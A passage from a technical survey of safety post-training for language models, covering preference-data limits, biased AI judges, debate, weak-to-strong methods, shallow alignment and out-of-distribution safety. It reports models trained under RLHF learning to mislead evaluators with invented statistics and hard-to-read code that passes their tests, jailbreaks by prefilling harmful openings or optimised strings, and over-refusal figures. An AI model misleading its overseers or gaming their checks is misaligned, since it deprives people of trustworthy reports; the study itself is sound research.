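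Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version of this. They treat each query as a voter and each strategy the model could use as a candidate. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for DPO and RLHF. In a DPO run it reports, performance got steadily worse on some of the 100 held-out examples, so the training was trading some prompts off against others in ways nobody had chosen.

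Disagreement can sometimes show how strong a preference is, since annotators should split more evenly when two replies are close. The Bradley-Terry model relies on this. But Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can rarely verify how the split relates to preference strength, and the three users above would produce a 67% majority without any noise.

Zhao and colleagues think these limits matter less for safety training than for reasoning. The limits hurt robust strategies, which do fairly well on every query but often lose individual comparisons. They may matter less for plain refusals, but I expect the painkiller question to be an exception, because the cautious answer is this kind of compromise.

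Zhao and colleagues show that a small number of absolute scores can keep the shortfall within a constant factor, and that annotators can supply them by flagging especially poor responses. Safe RLHF already does this by having annotators mark unsafe responses separately. In the example, a single flag on the answer given to the third user would tell the developer that it was especially poor, which the rankings don't show.

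### Remedies for noise and disagreement

Noise-robust versions of DPO use an estimate of the flip rate, $\epsilon$. The simplest, sometimes called conservative DPO, mixes in a little of the opposite label:

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, this loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so a mistaken label can't push the margin up without limit. Another version subtracts the opposite label's loss instead:

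$$\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

This loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels when averaged over random flips, but it makes training noisier and depends on a good estimate of $\epsilon$. If the developer assumes a flip rate of 30% when the true rate is 20%, the implied preference in the first example becomes $(0.74-0.3)/0.4$, or 110%, which no margin can fit. Neither loss helps with shared bias, because annotators who all prefer confident replies aren't flipping labels at random.

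When people really disagree, developers do better to keep the disagreement in the data. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of combining toxicity ratings before DPO:

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's only | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Averaging the ratings gives the model no more training data than using only the first rater's, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that extra data doesn't fully explain why keeping every rating did better. Averaging preserves a strong objection from one person that a majority vote would discard. Finer scales helped for a similar reason. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than yes-or-no ratings did.

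Separate labels for each criterion, as in Safe RLHF, also prevent one quality from hiding another. In Ali and colleagues' study, 20.8% of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic.

A diverse pool of annotators changes whose preferences go into the average, but training still produces a single model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default can't capture every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. For the painkiller question, recruiting more kinds of clinician would show the developer how much clinicians disagree, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

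### Written rules, AI judges and their own biases

To correct a bias that annotators share, the developer has to change which replies are rewarded. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level in the starting model. In the example with rare high-scoring flattery, the penalty would be 0.54 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. The method needs a detector that can identify false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model trained hard against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues tested the causes of sycophancy but not this remedy.

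An AI judge can apply a written rule against flattery without seeking anyone's approval, but it has biases of its own. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Pro pairs of correct solutions to mathematics and reasoning problems. One solution in each pair included a check of earlier steps, and the other didn't. The judge preferred the direct solution in a large majority of cases, even when given InstructGPT's labelling instructions. Training on its choices would discourage a model from checking its work.

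AI judges can also be too lenient about harm, as a comparison of SFT and DPO in six languages shows. Aakanksha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, which also judged the results. Safety examples made up 15% of the training mixture. SFT on the preferred responses reduced harmful replies by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. On general prompts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model to the original 71% of the time and the SFT model to the original 67.4% of the time. By these figures, the two methods were about equally safe, and DPO gave slightly better answers.

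The researchers then had native speakers check a sample of replies:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| SFT | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO without SFT | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

People found about twice as much harm as GPT-4 did in replies from three of the four models, although Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between them as high. For the original model, the figures imply that people found harm where GPT-4 did not in about 30% of all replies, while the reverse happened in about 4%. Errors that run so strongly in one direction are a bias that GPT-4's votes would share, so having it vote 32 times on each reply wouldn't remove them.

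GPT-4 and the human judges ranked the four models in the same order, so the comparison between methods holds, but GPT-4's absolute harm rates are unreliable. A developer who required fewer than 15% harmful replies would have approved the DPO model on GPT-4's figures, although people found harm in twice that share of its replies. A few hundred human checks per language would reveal the difference, if the people doing them understand the harm they are looking for.

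## When nobody can recognise the safe response

For some outputs, nobody available can tell whether they are safe. A user may have taken a painkiller with two other medicines and ask whether it's safe to wait until morning to get help, when the developer has annotators but no toxicologist. Or a model may write several thousand lines of code for a hospital's dosing pumps, with an error that only a rare combination of settings would trigger. In both cases, the annotators can judge which output is clearer and better argued, but they can't tell which one would hurt somebody.

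When annotators can't recognise the safe response, comparisons lose their usual advantage over demonstrations, which is that judging is easier than writing. Demonstrations can even be more trustworthy, because the developer can have reason to trust how they were produced. A poisons specialist at another institution might spend two hours on the reply about mixed medicines, looking up each interaction and asking a colleague, and the developer can use that reply as a target without being able to check it. Two replies sampled from a model haven't been researched in this way, so any information about safety has to come from the annotator who compares them. An annotator who can't see the danger will still pick one, usually the calmer or more thorough reply, and the label then records how safe the reply looks.

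### Training on mistaken approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model trains on approval of this kind. They used two tasks with known answers so they could tell when people were wrong. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

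Both models began with SFT, on answers and arguments written by people or on correct reference programs. The researchers then ran PPO. For the passages, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Finally, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes for each program:

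| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after PPO | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after PPO | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

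The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss, so the usual remedy of collecting more labels doesn't help either. If each evaluator is wrong 58.5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five evaluators is wrong 66% of the time.

The trained models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers, and to invent statistics or pick out misleading quotations. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In one example, the PPO-trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

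When Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran PPO with the true answers as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so PPO itself wasn't the cause. The evaluators spent about as long on the later outputs and earned more for correct verdicts, so reduced effort wasn't the cause either.

The time limit is a better objection. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes could only skim it. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors. But the first reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit, and training with it still made wrong answers more convincing. Neither task was about safety, and both models were small. The results show that the problem can arise under ordinary training, but not how large it would be for a frontier model answering medical questions.

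### AI judges on a task without an answer key

A capable AI judge might notice dangers that annotators miss, but it is hard to test one when there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used agreement among experts instead, for the task of choosing between AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests would miss. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

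Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. The benchmark therefore keeps just 92 pairs, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst with about 41%.

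With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 runs out of 100, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of all pairs and on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. This matters for preference training because the two responses in a preference pair also answer the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise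 estimate, but a safety judge could easily make the same mistake by preferring the reply that answers the overdose question most directly.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark's labels measure whether models agree with researchers, not whether the research would succeed. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and no web search. More reasoning improved Fable 5's score, which was 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, but helped the other leading models less consistently.

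Models do far better at research when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on a fixed problem and drew conclusions as the results came back. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute the best human expert needed to reach the same score. The two benchmarks test different skills, so comparing them can't isolate the cause, but the contrast suggests that developers shouldn't treat a model's success at scored research as a reason to trust its judgement of unverifiable outputs.

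### Weak labels for a stronger model

If every available label is poor, a developer can train on the poor labels and hope that the model does better than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by using a small model in place of a fallible person. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

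$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy from weak labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy from correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, then a strong model that reaches 70% has a PGR of one half.

The larger model can be more accurate than its labels because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and because scattered mistakes are harder to learn than the pattern behind the correct labels. Burns and colleagues strengthened this effect by adding a term to the loss that rewarded the larger model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5.

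PGR was much lower, usually about 10%, for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would raise accuracy from 60% to 62%. Reward models for safety do the same kind of task, so weak labels will probably help them less than the headline result suggests.

The method also fails when the supervisor's mistakes follow a simple pattern. If annotators always approve replies that cite statistics, a strong model can learn that rule as easily as it learns which replies are safe. The experiments also needed correct labels to show that the method had worked. Without such labels, a developer whose trained model disagreed with its annotators couldn't tell whether the model had avoided their mistakes or made new ones.

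### Labels that fit together

A developer can also do without the annotators' labels and look for labels that the model itself finds consistent. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method internal coherence maximization (ICM). It gives each set of labels $D$ a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

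The first term measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label $y_i$ after reading all the other examples with their labels. The second, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as labels that rank reply A above reply B in one place and below it in another. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches:

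1. It gives a few examples random labels. Eight worked well.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most probable, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes accepts the change anyway, less often as the search goes on.
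5. It repeats these steps, returning to earlier examples so that it can correct their labels.

Suppose the examples are four claims about which behaviour is less harmful. Two compare honesty with lying, and two compare writing correct code with cheating on its tests, with each comparison stated both ways round. If the labels favour honesty and correct code, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the others, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.42. Marking all four claims true might raise each probability to 0.99 and the total to −0.04. Those labels would score better but be useless, and the rule against contradictions excludes them because they endorse both sides of each comparison.

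Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on labels from ICM and from other sources. The table shows their accuracy on held-out examples:

| Task | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (human) |
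| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (correct) |

The last task comes closest to a judgement that no annotator can make, and was chosen because models are much better at it than people. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the training examples. Prompting the model with their labels worked much worse than prompting it with ICM's.

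In a larger test, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model for reinforcement learning on Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so the safety result shows that two reward models gave consistent results, not that either could detect a dangerous reply that people miss.

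ICM can only find concepts that the pretrained model already has and connects with the task. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues arbitrarily defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. ICM could also miss a company's rule about when to ask a user about suicide. The developer would have to write the rule into the task description and check that the model understood it.

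A more serious problem is that different concepts can produce equally coherent labels. "This reply is safe" and "most people would call this reply safe" give the same labels on easy examples and differ only on the cases that people get wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods such as ICM and debate as searches for the behaviour that is most probable, taken as a whole, under a pretrained model, and argues that this is the best available guide when labels are scarce. But if most of the model's training text repeats the same mistake about mixing medicines, the mistaken labels may be the more coherent ones. The result on common misconceptions is reassuring, but it came from a 70-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse than with correct labels.

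### Helping the judge

A developer can help a weak human judge instead of replacing them. In a critique, a model points out possible faults in a reply before the judge decides. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the judge chooses between them. For the question about mixed medicines, one copy might argue that the user can wait until morning, while the other quotes a warning from a drug reference book. The judge can check that the warning is in the book without knowing toxicology.

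*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on the same collection of passages that Wen, Zhong and colleagues used. The debaters could read the whole passage, but the judges could read only quotations from it that a program had confirmed. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

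Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained their first reward model on human verdicts from the debate project. They then trained a model with PPO, and it learned to win approval for wrong answers when nobody argued the other side. A developer who uses debate to collect labels should therefore keep the opposing debater when the reward model scores new answers. Otherwise, the reward model scores them without the opposing arguments that made its training labels accurate.

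Debate depends on the judge having something to check. Debaters can't quote a passage to settle how a user will react to a reply or whether a technique will work on future models. In the TASTE discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about such facts, and another 21% from different views on what makes a proposal valuable. Critiques are more likely to help with the 17% caused by misreading. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than paid reviewers did, but also reported bugs that weren't there.

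Discussion between experts helped less in TASTE than its final numbers suggest. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with other researchers was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards. It rose only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Discussion seems to have helped researchers learn which of their opinions to trust, without improving their opinions in general. A developer could therefore train only on labels that experts are strongly confident in after discussion, and send the remaining prompts to a specialist or leave them out. This would discard most of the labels, since researchers were strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons they made after the discussions.

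### How hard to train against a judge with a blind spot

A judge that misses some dangers can still improve a model if the developer doesn't train too hard against it. Suppose that 90% of a model's replies about mixed medicines are safe, 9% are openly dangerous, and 1% are dangerous but very convincing. The judge prefers safe replies to openly dangerous ones, but prefers the convincing replies to both. The developer trains the model on the judge's favourites by rejection sampling, as Meta did with Llama 2. If the model learns to reproduce those choices exactly, it ends up like this:

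| Replies sampled per prompt | Openly dangerous | Dangerous but convincing | All dangerous replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 0% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 0% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

Choosing between two replies reduces the danger by almost three-quarters, but choosing among 64 makes the model nearly five times as dangerous as it was at the start. The judge's scores rise in every row, so a developer who relied on them could not tell when to stop adding replies.

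SFT on demonstrations from a trusted source avoids this problem because no judge selects the replies. Among the other methods, online RLHF is probably at greater risk than basic DPO, as it is with shared annotator bias. In a fixed set of pairs sampled from this model, about one in 50 would contain a convincing dangerous reply, and the judge would nearly always mark that reply as better. Self-distillation doesn't reward approval, but the teacher may miss the same dangers as the judge.

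This ordering is mostly a prediction. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that their SFT models misled people less than the same models did after PPO, which supports part of it. But they didn't test DPO, and their SFT data came from careful writers and correct programs. Their experiment therefore compares SFT on good demonstrations with PPO on poor rewards, and doesn't show how SFT would do on answers that the same hurried evaluators had selected.

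A fair safety test of the three methods would use questions that specialists can answer, and hide the specialists' answers during training. General annotators would produce three sets of labels for the same replies, one with three minutes per reply, one with 30 minutes, and one with help from a critic. For each set, the developer would run SFT on the preferred replies, DPO on the pairs, and online RLHF with a reward model, then have the specialists count the dangerous replies from each trained model. Limiting the annotators' time would be better than flipping labels at random, because random flips don't favour replies that are wrong but convincing.

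A developer who can afford only a few days of a specialist's time should spend some of it reviewing the replies that the judge scores highest as training proceeds. Counting how many planted errors the judge catches is cheaper but can give false confidence. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the programs their own model had learned to write through PPO.

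## Whether the safety holds outside the training data

That detector failed because the programs it had to check differed from the ones on which it had worked. Safety training can fail in the same way, because a developer trains a model on a few thousand prompts and users then send it millions that look different.

### What to test

| Change | Example with the painkiller question | Sign of failure |
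|---|---|---|
| New topic | The user asks about insulin, which the training data never covered | The model states a dangerous amount |
| New phrasing | The user asks for a scene in which a character explains the dose | The character states the amount |
| Another language | The user asks in Swahili | The warning disappears, or the reply makes no sense |
| Long task with tools | An agent that manages a pharmacy account gets an instruction to order 300 tablets | The agent places the order |
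| Later fine-tuning | A company trains the model further on summaries of customer calls | The model answers questions it used to handle carefully |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | A parent asks for the largest safe dose for a child | The model refuses |

A model that refuses everything passes every test but the last, so developers should run that test with any of the others. Passing one test is also weak evidence of passing the others. Han and colleagues' SFT models blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks, but two of the three were weaker against an adaptive attacker.

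### Safety in the first few words

One reason for such failures is that safety training can act mostly on how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. At every position in those answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and its pretrained version:

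$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained models was large in the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer had started, the safety-trained model continued it much as the pretrained one would have.

Much of the safety also comes from a reply's opening words. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any further training.

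An ordinary test can't reveal shallow alignment, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Starts a harmful answer | Continues once started | Harmful answers in an ordinary test | Harmful answers if an attacker supplies the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Deep | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Anyone who runs an open model can write the beginning of its answer. Llama 2's chat model completed harmful answers 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens, and 57.0% when given the first 40.

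Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write demonstrations for SFT don't write answers that begin harmfully and then stop. Online RLHF trains on the model's own samples, so a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the middle of a harmful answer for the scorer to penalise. DPO trains on whole harmful answers when they are the rejected responses. But it sums its margin over all the tokens, so making the first word very improbable can produce most of that margin.

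### Making the safety deeper

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was SFT on 256 unnatural examples. In half of the training draws, the text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. The table shows how often attacks on Llama 2's chat model succeeded:

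| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a string of text optimised to break the model | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Trying unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two attacks closely resemble the new training examples, so the last two rows are better evidence that the safety generalised. The model's win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Ordinary SFT produced this safety improvement, so shallow alignment isn't inherent in the SFT loss. For the painkiller question, a developer could write examples that start to state a quantity and then switch to the clinician's answer.

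Later work found that DPO can also suppress unsafe text beyond the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. It also better resisted attempts to elicit unsafe responses by supplying their opening words.

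*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that the model continues to represent harm internally as it writes. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's activations there. The longer the answer ran, the more clearly these activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. A shallowly aligned model may therefore represent the harm well enough but not have learned to stop partway through an answer.

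### Fine-tuning that undoes the safety

Shallow safety is also easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens of its answers.

Training on harmless data also raised the rate, to 23.4% for dialogue summaries and 15.4% for database queries, but only to 3.3% for school mathematics. Gemma's rate hardly changed on any of the three, so developers can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

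To protect the opening, Qi and colleagues replaced the SFT loss at each token with

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start of training, each token gets the same correction as in SFT. The correction shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the safety-trained model, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The value of $\beta_t$ is 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that. Once a token has become 2.7 times as probable, its correction is 24% of its original size if it is one of the second to fifth tokens, and 95% if it comes later.

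With this loss, fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as without it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate to 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could require its customers to use such a loss, but nobody can enforce this on people who have downloaded the weights.

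### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

Many people expect online RLHF to hold up better on new prompts because of an experiment by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. These are the scores under the new rules:

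| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL's gains in the card game are small, so the gap between RL and SFT there comes more from the harm SFT did. Chu and colleagues also started RL from a model already trained with SFT, which they found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers.

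Ren, Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) replied in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that generalisation under SFT depends on three conditions. They fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning, then tested them on other subjects.

The first condition is enough training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained little outside mathematics and got worse at following instructions after one pass through the data, but improved on both after eight. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the GPQA science test, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%.

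The training data also matter. The same model's coding score was 37.5% before training. It rose to 55.1% after training on the default data but fell to 20.4% after training on short human solutions of mixed quality. Training on reasoning about a simple number game raised it to 43.8%, which suggests that the model had learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. The third condition is a capable model. Training on the same data helped the 14-billion-parameter model broadly, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse.

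Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO's results depend on its reward settings.

### What carries over to safety

Both papers mainly study reasoning tasks in which a program can check the answer. A safety scorer makes mistakes, and RL may generalise those mistakes too. Chu and colleagues' tests also changed which answer was correct. Translating the painkiller question into Swahili doesn't change what a good reply would be, so the collapse to 1.3% doesn't predict how well safety training generalises. The closest parallel in safety is a change of policy. For example, a model might learn from demonstrations to withhold quantities, and a hospital's system prompt might then state that all users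 are pharmacists. If the model had memorised its demonstrations, it would still withhold quantities.

Ren and colleagues' conditions are easier to apply. A developer who tests an SFT model after one pass through the data may underestimate it, and weak demonstrations may cause poor results on new topics. Google DeepMind's finding that SFT-only Gemini models were about as safe as the production versions is also evidence against a general rule that SFT memorises.

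Training on mathematics with long reasoning made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested for safety more likely to answer harmful requests. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning weakened safety much less. The models had learned to justify answering instead of refusing, for instance by calling a request educational. Such excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0% after training without it, and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the habit of persisting past obstacles in mathematics carried over to refusals. A developer should therefore test safety again after any reasoning training, but the result doesn't show that safety demonstrations fail to generalise, because the training data contained none.

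### Where the model computes a refusal

Two models can refuse equally often for different internal reasons, and the difference might predict which attacks will work. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models with SFT, with SFT on answers that included reasoning about safety, and with ORPO. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds to the SFT loss a term that favours the preferred response over the rejected one, and it needs no reference model. Each cell shows the share of jailbreaks that succeeded, then the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused:

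| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO stopped the most jailbreaks on every model. Adding reasoning to SFT did little to stop them but greatly reduced over-refusal. The comparison is not fully controlled, because ORPO needs rejected responses and so was trained on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while both kinds of SFT used 20,000.

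To find where each model computed its refusals, the researchers swapped internal activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much each swap changed the tendency to refuse. They looked at two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. The strongest effects were in late layers for every method, but the components differed:

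- In Llama, a single attention head that worked against refusal had the largest effect after SFT. After SFT with reasoning, one MLP dominated, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs.
- In Gemma, SFT and ORPO both spread refusal almost evenly over many components. SFT with reasoning gave an uneven pattern dominated by MLPs.
- In Qwen, MLPs dominated whichever method the researchers used.

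These patterns matched some of the weaknesses. After SFT, Llama and Gemma were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar changes of framing. Qwen resisted these framings better but remained vulnerable to requests written in code.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a method to meet three criteria: refusal shouldn't depend on a few components, steering the model towards safety shouldn't damage its other abilities, and small targeted edits should be able to correct its behaviour. They conclude that no method met all three. On Llama, every method failed the second, because pushing the model's activations towards refusal reduced its score on a knowledge test from around 30% to between zero and 4%. Gemma kept its knowledge under the same treatment, but steering a single attention head made it little safer after SFT and made over-refusal worse after ORPO. In Qwen, the heads had too little effect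 for this kind of edit to work.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The paper counts ORPO's over-refusal against it, but SFT refused more harmless prompts on all three models. It also counts the overhead of writing out reasoning against the second method, although overhead isn't one of the criteria. Gemma with reasoning came closest to meeting the criteria. It refused almost no harmless prompts, and steering five of its layers cut the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 percentage points, but more than a third of jailbreaks had succeeded before that steering.

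### Preference methods on unfamiliar prompts

A workshop paper at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, adds PPO and DPO to the comparison. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT on general instructions. They trained it with each method on the same mixture of general and safety preferences, the latter from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then measured how often it gave harmful answers on that data set's test prompts and on two other collections:

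| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 samples from the SFT model | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

KTO looks slightly safer than PPO on prompts like the training data, but it gave harmful answers 17 times as often as PPO on DataAdvisor. A developer who tested only on the familiar prompts would have wrongly chosen KTO.

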